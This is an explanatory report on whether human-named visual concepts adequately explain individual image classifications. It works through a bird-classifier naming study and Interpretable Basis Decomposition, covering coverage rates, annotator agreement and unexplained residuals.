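# Whether human-named visual concepts explain individual image classifications well enough to use

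## What an explanation by named concepts contains

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as bird species, kinds of room or diseases of the retina. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are trained rather than programmed with sorting rules. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of pictures, and a person who reads the weights afterwards learns almost nothing about why the network classified a particular photograph as a mallard. Explanation by named concepts is one attempt to show why. It picks out the few internal quantities that contributed most to a classification and labels each with an everyday word, such as "eye" or "wing".

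An explanation by named concepts usually leaves out part of what the classifier responded to. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) had five people name what a bird classifier responded to. Most classifications got at least one name, but for most of the five people, fewer than half were fully named. Whether an explanation this incomplete is good enough to use depends on what is missing and what the user needs it for.

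### From pixels to a class score

A network processes a picture in layers. The first layer computes new numbers from the pixels' colour values, and each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A *feature* here means a unit inside the network, or a direction (a fixed mixture of several units), whose strength on an image contributes to the class score. Early layers tend to respond to simple properties and later ones to larger things. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a network in which an early feature responds to yellow and a late one to wheels.

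The last step is plain arithmetic. For each class, the network multiplies the strength of every feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

class score = bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The classifier's final layer multiplies each feature's strength by the weight a class gives that feature. The product is the feature's contribution to the class's score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes the final layer in this form for two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT and Swin. If a feature has a strength of 3.0 in a photograph and the class "mallard" gives it a weight of 2.0, it adds 6.0 to the mallard score. A negative product lowers the class's score.

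We therefore know exactly how the last layer computes a score, but not what the features, the x's, respond to. The bird classifier had 4,096 features in the layer that Hamidi-Haines and colleagues set out to explain. Because nobody can read a sum with thousands of terms, they attached a small extra network for each class, trained to reproduce the class score from only five features.

### Where and what

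The usual explanation of an image classification contains no words. A heat map is a colour-coded overlay that shows how much each region of the image mattered, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) ranks it as the most common presentation among methods that highlight regions. A heat map can be computed for the whole class score or for a single feature. A heat map for a single feature is called an *activation map* and shows the region that made the feature respond.

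A heat map shows where in an image the evidence was, but not what it was. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) illustrates this with bird species. The heat maps mostly highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look nearly the same, and the reader has to guess whether the head's colour, texture or shape made the difference. *CRAFT* (2022) gives this gap as part of the reason heat maps have limited practical value. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, add that pixel importance weights apply to a single image, whereas people reason with groups of similar examples.

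A heat map shows where the evidence for a classification is in an image, and a concept name adds what that evidence is. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives a good example, an ox that a network classified as a dalmatian. A heat map would presumably have marked the animal's hide, where anyone would expect the evidence to be. The method attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to the concept "spotted", which explains the mistake.

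Named concepts also keep their meaning from one image to the next. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) track the concept "maple neck" through several photographs of electric guitars, and it marks the neck each time. The leading unnamed factor from a rival method marks a different part of the guitar in each photograph, so a reader cannot learn what "factor 1" means. Counting how often a classifier relied on a given thing requires some consistency of this kind.

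A *visual concept* is a group of image regions that a person or a program treats as the same kind of thing, and its *name* is the word or phrase attached to the group. People can form a group without having a good word for it, and the annotators in the bird study were free to leave a group unnamed. A name is also a claim that could be false. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that gives every image a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). On that definition, naming a feature "wheel" means claiming that the feature's strength follows the presence of wheels on images the person who chose the name never saw.

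### One image, worked through

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 10.0 for "mallard". To keep the sums easy, the bias is zero and no feature lowers the score. Four features contribute to the score, and a person has named the one that contributes most.

| Feature | Contribution | Running total | Significant? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 (60%) | yes | "eye" |
| B | 2.5 | 8.5 (85%) | yes | none |
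| C | 1.0 | 9.5 (95%) | yes | none |
| D | 0.5 | 10.0 (100%) | no | none |

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues count a feature as a *significant activation* if it belongs to the smallest set of features that together supply at least 90% of the positive evidence for a class on one image. For example, if features A and B supply only 85% of that evidence and adding C brings the total to at least 90%, then A, B and C are significant activations and D is not.

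An image is partially covered if at least one of its significant activations has a name, and completely covered if all of them do. The mallard image is only partially covered, because one in three of its significant activations has a name. A collection's *partial coverage* and *complete coverage* are the shares of its images that meet each condition.

The *named share* is the fraction of the class score that comes from named concepts, here 6.0 out of 10.0, or 60%. The *unnamed remainder* is the other 4.0. It includes the 0.5 from feature D, which did not need a name under the 90% rule.

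These measures can differ widely. If C has a name instead of A, the image is still partially covered and one of its three significant activations is still named, but the named share of the score drops from 60% to 10%. If B and C have names but A does not, two of the three activations are named, but the share is 35%. Even complete coverage leaves 5% of this score unnamed. A high figure for partial coverage guarantees very little by itself, because the named activations might all be minor contributors.

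Published examples come out close to the invented one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, break down the score of a photograph that a network classified as a living room. "Wall" supplies 24.8%, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, some smaller named concepts follow, and 40.2% remains as an unlabelled residual. That makes a named share of about 60%. For a topiary garden, "hedge" leads with 21%, six more names add another 33%, and the residual is 46%. (Two of the six are "tail" and "sheep", possibly because gardeners like to clip hedges into animals.)

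Percentages from different papers can't be compared directly, however. Real sums contain negative terms, so a concept's share of the positive evidence differs from its share of the final score. If a fifth feature took 2.0 off the mallard score, the 6.0 from named features would still be 60% of the positive evidence but 75% of the final score of 8.0. The percentages that Akash and colleagues print beside their concepts measure how much each concept helps to rebuild the network's internal activations. A concept could matter a good deal for that and only slightly for the class score.

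The cut-off also matters. Geng and colleagues add features in order of contribution and stop as soon as the predicted class scores higher than every other class, rather than at 90%. The median number of features needed is one for ResNet, three for ViT, four for ConvNeXt and seven for Swin. If feature A alone were enough to put "mallard" ahead, their rule would select only A, and the single name "eye" would cover the image completely, although 40% of the score would still have no name.

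### Two losses that are easy to confuse

An explanation can miss part of a decision in two ways. The features it uses may not fully account for the decision, or they may fully account for it but have no names. Both leave a gap between what the network did and what the words describe, which is probably why discussions of "incomplete" explanations tend to treat them as the same problem.

The first loss occurs whenever a method replaces the network's internal numbers with a smaller or tidier set. Suppose the original classifier had given the mallard a score of 13.0, and the four features recover only 10.0 of it. The named 6.0 is then 46% of the true score, but the table above would not show this. Kůr and colleagues split the loss further by asking how well the concepts rebuild the internal activations, how closely the rebuilt activations reproduce the output, and whether the separate contributions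 add up to the original score. None of these measurements involves the concepts' names. In methods that discover concepts automatically, people name the concepts afterwards by looking at example images and deciding what they have in common.

In the bird study, the small networks matched the original class scores closely, with a typical error of 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 50. But in most bird categories, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the significant activations unnamed, so almost all of the loss came from missing names rather than from errors in matching the scores.

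In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built a classifier in which each class score is exactly the sum of its concept contributions. On one image, for example, yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Some of the concepts nevertheless match no label in a standard collection of annotated object parts. One responds to ships' masts, which the annotators had not marked, and another to the blaze on a dog's face, a finer division than the annotators used. English has words for both. An "unnamed" concept is often only missing from the list of labels used, and a longer list or more detailed annotation would leave fewer such concepts unmatched.

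More vocabulary would not help with the opposite failure, where every item has a fitting word but the decision still goes unexplained, because the fault lies in the features. Akash and colleagues object to methods that describe individual units of a network without testing whether the described concept influenced the prediction. Yeh and colleagues warn that several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the one it mainly depends on remains undiscovered.

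### What the analyst wants

How much either loss matters depends on what the explanation is used for. The least demanding use is understanding a single prediction. If someone wants to know why the model classified an ox as a dalmatian, it is a decent answer that the concept "spotted" contributed more than half the score, even though this leaves out a large part of the score.

A typical fault to look for when debugging is reliance on a *spurious cue*, a property of the images that predicts the label in the data but is not part of what the label means, such as water behind the ducks. One name can be enough to reveal such a fault. If feature A in the worked image had turned out to respond to water, the analyst would have found the problem, and the blanks beside B and C would hardly matter. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues meant this sort of discovery when they spoke of catching a network that makes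 the right decision for the wrong reason. It is less clear how well this works in practice. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, who study how developers debug image classifiers, observe that people often present explanations as obvious debugging tools, with little understanding of which kind helps at which step.

An auditor has to confirm that a fault is absent, and the unnamed parts of an explanation make this difficult. An auditor who reads "eye, 60%" cannot rule out that the unnamed feature B responds to water. Akash and colleagues describe their named maps of retinal photographs as an auditable record because a doctor can check each clinical term against the region it marks and object when the two disagree. These checks help an auditor assess the named evidence but not the rest.

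Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this. Some hold that partial names suffice, at least if the explanation also shows the size of the remainder, as the living-room example does with its 40.2%. Others want proof that the concepts account for the decision before they are given names. Yeh and colleagues describe a score, called completeness, for how well a model's outputs can be recovered from a set of concepts alone. A more radical proposal is to build the classifier on names from the start instead of explaining a finished network. The result is a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts named concepts first and then the class from those concepts. Akash and colleagues object that the model with the explanation is then no longer the model in use. Finally, some doubt that people need names. *CRAFT* and *VisionLogic* show users the relevant image regions and leave them to recognise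 the pattern, and Geng and colleagues tested their version on 465 participants.

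## The bird-classifier study that measured partial and complete naming

The measures of partial and complete coverage come from a small study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues at Oregon State University. They released it in 2018 and presented a shorter version at a workshop in 2019. Their group had deliberately avoided fitting a network's features to a preset list of words. In a 2021 retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the group argued that human categories could mislead because people and machines may not reason alike, and that a network might use something for which people have no concept yet. So in the bird study, people looked at the features the network had already learned and named what they could.

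### Five features in place of 4,096

The classifier sorted photographs into 200 bird species. The small extra network that reproduces a species' score from five features is an explanation network, which Qi, Khorram and Li had introduced in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (2017). It passes the classifier's 4,096 numbers through layers of 800 and then 100 units to produce the five features, and the weighted sum of these features is the substitute score. The classifier's own weights do not change.

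A network trained only to reproduce the score could do it trivially, with one feature equal to the score itself. That would be perfectly accurate and explain nothing. Training therefore minimises a sum of several penalties, of which these matter most:

loss = error in the class score + β × error in rebuilding the 4,096 features + η × overlap among the five features

The constants β and η set how much each penalty counts. The rebuilding penalty forces the five features to carry information about the original layer as well as the score. Rebuilding everything would bring in information unrelated to the species, so Qi and colleagues made this penalty grow only logarithmically with the error on each original feature. The explanation network can therefore rebuild some of the 4,096 original features poorly without adding much to the penalty. The overlap penalty discourages the five features from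 being strong on the same images. Qi and colleagues stopped at five because additional features did not improve the match and ended up with a weight of zero.

The substitute matches the original score very closely. When Qi and colleagues replaced a species' score with the substitute, 99.99% of test classifications stayed the same, but each test used 2,000 photographs of other birds and only eight to ten of the species in question. Most of the 2,000 were probably never close to being classified as that species. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested photographs of the species itself. Accuracy was identical with the substitute scores for 11 of their 12 species. For the twelfth, the green jay, it rose from 94.7% to 96.5%, a difference of one photograph out of 57.

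Qi and colleagues also tested whether the five features' heat maps highlight the right parts of the picture. They kept only the highlighted regions, filled in the rest artificially, and ran the original classifier on the result. Its accuracy over 30 species fell from 88.0% to 84.3%, compared with a fall to 67.4% when they used a single heat map for the whole class score. The five maps together therefore mark most of what the classifier needs, so it is reasonable to ask people to name the features.

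The naming study's "test set" probably consisted mostly of training images. Qi and colleagues trained each explanation network on 50 photographs of its species and kept the remaining eight to ten for testing, while the naming study used between 44 and 60 photographs per species. This hardly matters for the scores, since the average error in the 2017 experiments was 0.08 on training images and 0.17 on new ones, on a scale that usually runs to 50. But nobody checked whether the heat maps are as easy to name on new photographs.

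### How five people sorted the maps

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used the 90% rule to select the significant activations for every photograph. They found 1,502 across 691 photographs, or about 2.2 each, with species averages ranging from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay. They turned each activation into an activation map using Excitation Backprop, which starts at the feature and passes its strength back, layer by layer, through the units that contributed to it until it reaches the pixels.

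The maps always show evidence for the bird's true species, even on photographs that the classifier got wrong. It misclassified 35% of the common tern photographs. An analyst with a full set of names for one of these would know what evidence supported "common tern", but not why another species scored higher.

Annotators saw all the maps for one species at once, in a pool of unlabelled examples. They could group maps, type in names, move maps between groups, merge groups, leave maps in the pool or discard them as noise. The researchers chose this layout because earlier work had found that people label images more efficiently and consistently when they can compare many at once and choose which to label. The display did not separate the maps by feature, so the annotators grouped them by appearance alone, and they were not asked to identify the species.

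The researchers told annotators not to make groups for things that appeared in only one or two images. Some annotators did so anyway, and the researchers deleted every group with fewer than three images before the analysis. A map with only one lookalike therefore presumably counted as unnamed, even if an annotator had given it a sensible name.

### Which maps stayed unnamed

In most species, 20% to 40% of the significant activations were unnamed. Partial coverage was still high, but complete coverage stayed below 50% for most annotators. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues published the coverage rates only as bar charts, but partial coverage can be calculated for four species from their summaries of one annotator's names. This annotator gave at least one name to 90% of the Laysan albatross photographs, 95% of the crested auklets, 91% of the green jays and 98% of the black-capped vireos.

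Adding annotators hardly increased the share of maps that were named. At least one of the five people named not many more maps than a typical person named alone. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that none did. If each annotator had skipped 30% of the maps at random, all five would have skipped the same map only 0.3⁵ of the time, or about once in 400 maps. The blanks evidently had more to do with the maps than with the people, and a sixth annotator would probably have skipped most of the maps that the other five had all skipped.

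Hamidi-Haines and colleagues give three reasons for the blanks. In most cases, they write, one activation dominates the decision and the others are too weak to produce a recognisable pattern. Some maps looked like noise, highlighting the edge of the picture or a piece of background with no clear meaning, which the researchers regard as a possible warning about the classifier. Other maps made sense to the annotator, but too few similar maps existed to form a group, a problem that more photographs might fix.

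Weak activations are a plausible explanation, but the study contains little evidence to test it. Under the 90% rule, if one feature supplies 89% of the evidence and the next supplies 2%, both are significant. The contributions can also be more even. Qi and colleagues give the example of a green-tailed towhee, one of the species in the naming study, in which the green feathers contribute 37.2 to the score and the red crown contributes 28.5, so the crown is clearly not a weak activation. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues do not publish the contributions next to the names, so the named share of the scores remains unknown. If they are right about the dominant activation, that share is usually much higher than the low complete coverage suggests.

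The mapping method may also have caused some of the blanks. The group concedes in its retrospective that Excitation Backprop "was not always reliable". Heat maps of this family tend to highlight conspicuous places such as strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them, so a feature that responds to something meaningful could still produce a meaningless map. The same fault could also produce names too easily, since the eye is about the most conspicuous small spot on a bird.

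### Why the two coverage rates differ so much

A large gap between partial and complete coverage does not require anything strange about the maps. Suppose an annotator has a 70% chance of naming any significant activation, each photograph has two of them, and the chances are independent. Then:

partial coverage = 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

complete coverage = 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

These figures are close to what the study found, and both describe the same annotator, who has a 70% success rate. If the annotator has a chance *p* of naming each activation and a photograph has *n* activations, partial coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ and complete coverage is *p*ⁿ. With three activations instead of two and the same success rate, partial coverage rises to 97% and complete coverage drops to 34%.

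The assumption of independence is certainly false, but dropping it changes less than one might expect. When every photograph has exactly two significant activations, the partial and complete coverage rates always add up to twice the share of activations with names, because a photograph with two named activations counts towards both rates and a photograph with one counts only towards partial coverage. If 70% of activations have names, the rates must add up to 140%, so partial coverage of 95% means complete coverage of 45%, however the names are distributed. The two rates are equal, at 70% each, only if every photograph has names for both activations or for neither.

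In the study, the rates of partial and complete naming differ from the independent case for several reasons. If dominant activations are easier to name, with a 90% chance against 50% for weaker ones, the average is still 70%, but the two rates move apart, to 95% and 45%. A blurred or oddly posed photograph brings the rates closer together, because it may spoil all of its maps at once. The group-size rule also makes naming in one photograph depend on others, since a rare pattern gets a name only if it appears at least three times.

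The number of activations also varies, and when a photograph has only one, partial and complete coverage are the same. The northern fulmar had 73 significant activations on 60 photographs. If every photograph had at least one, then at least 47 had exactly one, and its partial and complete rates can differ by at most 22 percentage points. The green jay, with almost three per photograph, could have a much larger gap. Part of the variation in complete coverage between species therefore comes from how many features the 90% rule selected, and would appear even if people found every species equally easy to name.

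### Whether the annotators agreed

People who name the same maps can group them differently. To compare two annotators, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues first divided the number of maps that both had named by the number that either had named. This overlap averaged 0.79. The researchers then took the maps that both people had named and looked for the best match between one person's groups and the other's.

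The workshop version contains a worked example with two annotators and 56 shared maps. One annotator's "wing" group and the other's "open wing" group have 23 maps in common, their two "eye" groups have 12, and "beak" and "nose" have 7. If each group can match only one of the other annotator's groups, these pairs account for 42 of the 56 maps, an agreement of 0.75. A looser rule lets one annotator's group match several of the other's, so a single "eye" group can match "eye", "head" and "head and wing". Under this rule, 54 of the 56 maps match, an agreement of 0.96.

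Agreement averaged 0.78 across all species and pairs of annotators with one-to-one matching, and 0.91 when groups could split. One-to-one agreement ranged from 0.69 for the mallard and the common tern to 0.96 for the red-winged blackbird. The higher average when groups could split suggests that annotators mostly disagreed about how finely to divide the bird and seldom about what belongs together.

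The study gives no baseline for these agreement scores. In the vireo summary, "eye" makes up 46 of the 51 names. If two people each put 90% of the maps into one large group, their groups must share at least 80% of the maps. The average one-to-one agreement for the vireo was 0.86, only slightly higher than two careless annotators could have reached by putting nearly everything in one group. The same score would be much stronger evidence of agreement for a species with several groups of similar size.

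Agreement about words was much weaker. The researchers checked whether the two names for matched groups meant the same thing, counting "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. Weighted by the number of maps, 0.57 of the one-to-one matches met this test. Species averages ranged from 0.30 for the green-tailed towhee to 0.98 for the red-winged blackbird. When the researchers also accepted pairs in which one term includes the other, the overall figure rose to 0.98. This standard is generous because it lets "wing" match "wing and eye". Some pairs still failed, such as "tail" with "wing" and "feet" with "wing shape", and some names, such as "multiple parts captured", were too vague to compare.

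Some of the mismatches probably arose because annotators had different habits for naming maps. One might label a map "eye" after its brightest spot, while another might include the dimmer areas and label it "head and wing". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that the exact meanings of the words "should not be trusted", although the broader relations between them are more reliable.

Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that, of the maps named by at least one of two people, about 62% were in one-to-one matching groups (0.79 × 0.78) and about 35% were in matching groups with equivalent names (0.62 × 0.57). An analyst who reads one person's explanations can be fairly confident that someone else would have grouped the maps similarly, but not that they would have used the same word.

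### One feature, several concepts

If each feature corresponded to one visual concept, somebody could name the five features of a species once, and the names would apply to every future photograph. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used two purity scores to measure how close the study came to this. The first is the share of a feature's named maps that belong to its most common concept. For example, if an annotator put six of a feature's ten named maps under "crown" and four under "neck", the feature's purity is 0.6. The second score is the largest share of a concept's maps that come from a single feature.

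| Purity score | Question it answers | Average over 12 species | Lowest species | Highest species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept to feature | Do the maps in one named group come from one feature? | 0.71 | 0.59 (common tern) | 0.90 (northern fulmar) |
| Feature to concept | Do the maps of one feature fall into one named group? | 0.57 | 0.37 (common tern) | 0.77 (red-winged blackbird) |

(These averages come from the published scores for each species. The averages printed for the individual annotators are lower, at 0.65 to 0.67 and 0.48 to 0.58, apparently because someone divided the totals by 13 instead of 12.)

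A typical feature of the common tern had barely more than a third of its named maps in its largest group. The research group's retrospective explains how this can happen. In its example, three of six photographs of a species show mark A and the other three show mark B, and either mark is enough to recognise the bird. Training rewards a small number of features that do not overlap, and a single feature meaning "A or B" fully satisfies that objective. Something like this happened in the explanation network for the downy woodpecker, where one feature's map lies on the red head patch in males and on a different area in females, which lack the patch.

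The researchers had no automatic way to measure whether a feature stands for one thing, so they developed interactive naming, in which people separate the mixed maps by eye. The resulting names belong to individual maps, not to features. Feature 2 can mean "crown" on one photograph and "neck" on the next, so when it is strong on a new photograph, someone has to look at the map and sort it to know which word applies. The study therefore explains the 691 photographs that its annotators worked through but provides no rule for explaining new ones.

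### Reading the printed summaries

Naming a whole collection was meant to produce summaries, which list how often each combination of names occurred. The table gives the published percentages for the four species as numbers of photographs. It counts a name once for each photograph on which it appears.

| Species | Photographs | Significant activations | Names in the summary | Photographs without any name | Most frequent explanation |
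|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laysan albatross | 60 | 118 | 95 | 6 | "eye" and "close wing" (34) |
| Crested auklet | 44 | 108 | 59 | 2 | "crown"; "wing"; "beak" and "wing" (11 each) |
| Green jay | 57 | 167 | 93 | 5 | "throat" and "forehead" (37) |
| Black-capped vireo | 51 | 81 | 51 | 1 | "eye" (45) |

Some of these results show things about the classifier that an accuracy figure would not. It seems to have recognised most albatrosses in one way, but the auklets in at least three, each covering a quarter of the photographs.

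The vireo row is harder to interpret. For 45 of the 51 photographs, or 88%, the explanation is the single word "eye". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues take this to mean that the network used only the eye area, and suggest that a practitioner might either doubt the classifier or learn that the eye is enough to identify a vireo. But the 51 photographs had 81 significant activations and the summary contains only 51 names, so it leaves out 30 activations.

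They could have gone missing in two ways. An explanation in this study is a set of names, so two maps both named "eye" appear as one "eye". Alternatively, the annotator may have left the second map unnamed. According to the 2018 description of the method, an unnamed activation should appear in the explanation as "other", but "other" does not occur anywhere in the printed summaries. They use only "unlabeled", always by itself, apparently for photographs on which the annotator named nothing.

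A reader therefore cannot tell a complete explanation from a partial one. If every vireo photograph had at least one significant activation, then at most 29 of the 45 "eye" photographs had more than one, and at least 16 were complete explanations. The other 29 might have two maps of the eye, or one of the eye and one of something else, such as a twig. Concluding that the network looked only at the eye would be right in the first case but wrong in the second.

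Even the word is uncertain here, because the vireo was among the species with the least agreement on names. Only 35% of the matched maps had names with equivalent meanings, although people grouped the maps in much the same way. Another annotator's summary of the same photographs might well have had "head" in most rows, and a practitioner would probably be much less suspicious of a classifier that relies on the head.

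The same omission is larger for the green jay. Its photographs had 2.9 significant activations on average, but no row of the summary contains more than two names. Printing "other" wherever it applied, with the number of maps behind each name, would have removed the ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

### The follow-up and the limits of the evidence

The same five researchers tested the method on two visual recognition tasks in a later user study, *User-Guided Global Explanations for Deep Image Recognition* (2021). The abstract reports that participants produced a small number of visual concepts "sufficient for explanation", and that they agreed significantly in both their concepts and the resulting summaries of how often each reason for a classification occurred. This is some evidence that the approach works on more than one task. However, the abstract does not define "sufficient", which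 could mean anything from one name per image to all of them. It also gives no coverage rates, so it does not show whether the low complete coverage of 2018 had improved.

The original figures come from five annotators and 12 of the 200 species, and the researchers do not explain how they chose either. Qi and colleagues used VGG19, a network design from 2014, for their bird experiments, and the naming study appears to have used the same classifier. Birds are also a favourable subject because they have a standard set of parts with short, familiar names. Annotators might have far fewer words for what a classifier detects in tissue samples or satellite images. But a better mapping method or purer features could raise the coverage.

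A more serious gap is that Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did not give the names to a second group of people to see whether that group found a flaw, predicted a mistake or trusted the classifier more appropriately. They write that even partial explanations can help to find flaws and build trust, but the closest they came to testing this was a separate experiment with the explanation network's heat maps, which had no names on them. Non-experts' accuracy at telling five similar kinds of seagull apart rose from 56% to 72% when they could see the maps.

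## The view that partial names are enough if the remainder is shown

The annotators in the bird study left most photographs with some names and some blanks. One response is to accept the blanks, list the names with the share of the class score they account for, and let the analyst decide whether that is enough. Nobody seems to have argued for this position in full. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues make several of the claims it needs in passing, and Zhou and colleagues built a method that measures how much of the score the names leave unexplained. The reasoning that connects these pieces is this report's reconstruction, and neither group has endorsed all of it.

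### Why one name can be enough

Zhou and colleagues describe two photographs that VGG16, a convolutional network, may have classified correctly for the wrong reasons. It recognised a crosswalk, but part of its evidence matched the concept "airplane". It also recognised a market, but part of its evidence matched "sofa". An analyst can find these matches suspicious without the rest of either explanation.

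Hamidi-Haines and colleagues assert this in general terms without arguing for it, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. One example is enough to show that a classifier counted something irrelevant as evidence, and naming more concepts later would not refute it.

The unnamed activations may also matter less than their number suggests if most of them are weak, as Hamidi-Haines and colleagues believe. Requiring complete coverage counts an unnamed activation that supplies 2% of the evidence the same as one that supplies 40%. This step of the argument is also a reconstruction.

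Blanks can serve as warnings, as the bird study suggested for maps that highlight the edge of the picture. Evidence from the edge is worth checking whether or not anyone has a word for it. But the warning has to be limited to these blanks, because if every blank counted, more than half of the photographs would be flagged for most annotators, and the analyst would soon ignore the warnings.

The last claim is that an explanation does not mislead if it states how much it leaves out. "Eye" by itself suggests that the network used nothing else, and "eye, 60%; unexplained, 40%" avoids that suggestion. Zhou and colleagues come close to this claim when they count the measured residual as part of what makes their explanations faithful to the network. Someone would still have to test whether readers draw the right conclusion from the number.

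### Measuring the remainder

Zhou and colleagues' method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, starts from a fixed vocabulary taken from Broden, a collection of images whose contents people have outlined and labelled. The researchers kept only the objects and parts of objects with at least ten images each, which left 660 concepts in about 30,000 images.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for each concept in the network's last convolutional layer, which represents a picture as a coarse grid with a list of feature strengths for every cell. For each concept, they trained a small classifier to tell from a cell's list whether the concept was present there. They used 20 negative examples for every positive one, and chose the negatives over five rounds to include the most instructive. Each classifier has a list of weights, one for each feature. To get the concept's direction, *q*, they subtracted the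 average of all the concepts' weight lists from its weights and scaled the result to a length of one.

A class has its own list too, the final-layer weights *w*. Because the lists have the same length, *w* can be written as a mixture of concept directions plus whatever the mixture fails to reproduce:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

The *s* values are the amounts of each concept in the mixture, and *r* is the residual. The procedure adds one concept at a time. At each step it tries every candidate, recalculates all the *s* values, and keeps the candidate that leaves the shortest *r*. This greedy search never reconsiders the concepts it has already chosen, so a different set of the same size might fit better.

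Zhou and colleagues don't allow negative *s* values because people find "not a sofa" harder to understand than "sofa". They therefore deliberately leave some easily named evidence in the residual, such as the absence of sky in an indoor scene.

Multiplying both sides of the equation by the feature strengths of one image, *a*, splits that image's class score:

class score = s₁(q₁·a) + s₂(q₂·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a + bias

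Each term except the last two is the contribution of a named concept, and *r·a* is the contribution of the residual. The split is exact because *r* is defined as whatever the named concepts don't capture.

A small example with three features shows how the two steps differ. Suppose the class weights are (3, 2, 2), the direction for "sofa" is (1, 0, 0), and the direction for "wall" is (0, 1, 0). Choosing "sofa" first leaves (0, 2, 2), which has length 2.8, while choosing "wall" first leaves (3, 0, 2), which has length 3.6. The procedure therefore picks "sofa", then "wall", and leaves a residual of (0, 0, 2).

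| Feature strengths in the image | "Sofa" | "Wall" | Residual | Score | Residual's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 0.5) | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| (1, 1, 5) | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 67% |

Both rows have the same class and residual direction, but the names explain nearly all of one score and a third of the other. An analyst therefore needs the remainder for the specific image, since a figure for the class could be far off. In the first image, "wall" contributes most, although the procedure chose it second.

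The same arithmetic produces a heat map for each concept and one for the residual, and together these maps add up to the usual heat map for the class. An analyst can therefore see where the unnamed evidence is in the image, even without knowing what it is.

Whether the equation is exact depends on the network's design. It holds as written for ResNet, where a single weighted sum follows the last convolutional layer. VGG16 and AlexNet have several more layers after that point, so Zhou and colleagues replace *w* with the gradient, which measures how the class score would respond to small changes in that image's features. The gradient is a local approximation. The "airplane" and "sofa" examples both come from VGG16, so their percentages are less reliable than those for a ResNet, though the examples are still good reasons to investigate.

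Anyone can try the method on another classifier with CSAILVision's *IBD*, the public demonstration code. It has a setting for loading one's own model, but it was written for a very old version of PyTorch.

### Topiary and living room

Zhou and colleagues report the residual for two photographs. The table gives their figures, except for the share of the unlisted living-room concepts, which was calculated by subtraction.

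| Topiary garden | Share | Living room | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hedge" | 20.99% | "wall" | 24.8% |
| "palm" | 7.57% | "sofa" | 9.3% |
| "tail" | 6.60% | "table" | 6.25% |
| "brush" | 5.72% | other named concepts | 19.45% |
| "sculpture" | 5.17% | | |
| "sheep" | 4.53% | | |
| "flower" | 3.44% | | |
| residual | 45.97% | residual | 40.2% |

The garden's percentages add up to 99.99%, so the seven names are the complete list. "Tail" and "sheep" account for 11% of the score, or about a fifth of the named part. Zhou and colleagues do not comment on either name.

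The names could be apt if the network responds to bushes clipped into animals. They could also reflect only which words happen to be in the vocabulary, because the procedure chooses whichever of the 660 directions shortens the residual most, and nobody checks whether its name makes sense. Sheep are woolly and rounded, like clipped bushes, and usually stand on grass, so a classifier trained to find sheep may also respond to clipped bushes and lawns.

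The heat map for "sheep" would help decide between these explanations, depending on whether it marks an animal-shaped bush or the ground. Another check would be to run the method on photographs of gardens with only cones and spheres. The coefficient for "sheep" is the same for every photograph of the class, so if the concept still contributed 4% or 5% to the scores of these photographs, animal shapes could not be the reason.

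"Airplane" in the crosswalk should be treated the same way. It looks worse than "sheep" because an innocent explanation is slower to come to mind, but there may be one. Airplanes are often photographed on tarmac with painted lines, and so are crosswalks. A suspicious name is a reason to look at the photograph, and sometimes the name itself will turn out to be wrong.

The living room explanation has a different problem, which is that its figure leaves out some of the named concepts. Named concepts supply about 60% of the score, but the three printed in the figure supply only 40.35%, almost exactly as much as the residual. What matters to a reader is the share without a printed name, which is about 60% of the score rather than the 40% in the residual. Most of the other explanations in the paper also show only the top three concepts.

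"Wall" is also less informative than its 24.8% suggests, because bedrooms and kitchens have walls too. If "wall" adds about the same amount to the bedroom score, it doesn't explain why the network chose "living room" over "bedroom". A concept can add a lot to one class's score but have little effect on the choice between classes, and percentages for a single class don't show when this happens.

Both examples have smaller residuals than usual. Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% across ResNet50's scene classifications, and they take this to mean that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the explained concepts. They do not say whether they averaged over class scores or over the lengths of the residual vectors. If they averaged over scores, the named concepts typically account for about 34% of a class score.

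The bird study's optimism about dominant activations applies less well to the two scene examples, where the residual is larger than any named concept. The residual may consist of many small pieces, so comparing it with single concepts is not quite fair, but an analyst cannot assume that the named concepts are the main evidence. Zhou and colleagues add that a larger vocabulary might not close the gap, because a decision may depend on visual features that match no natural human concept.

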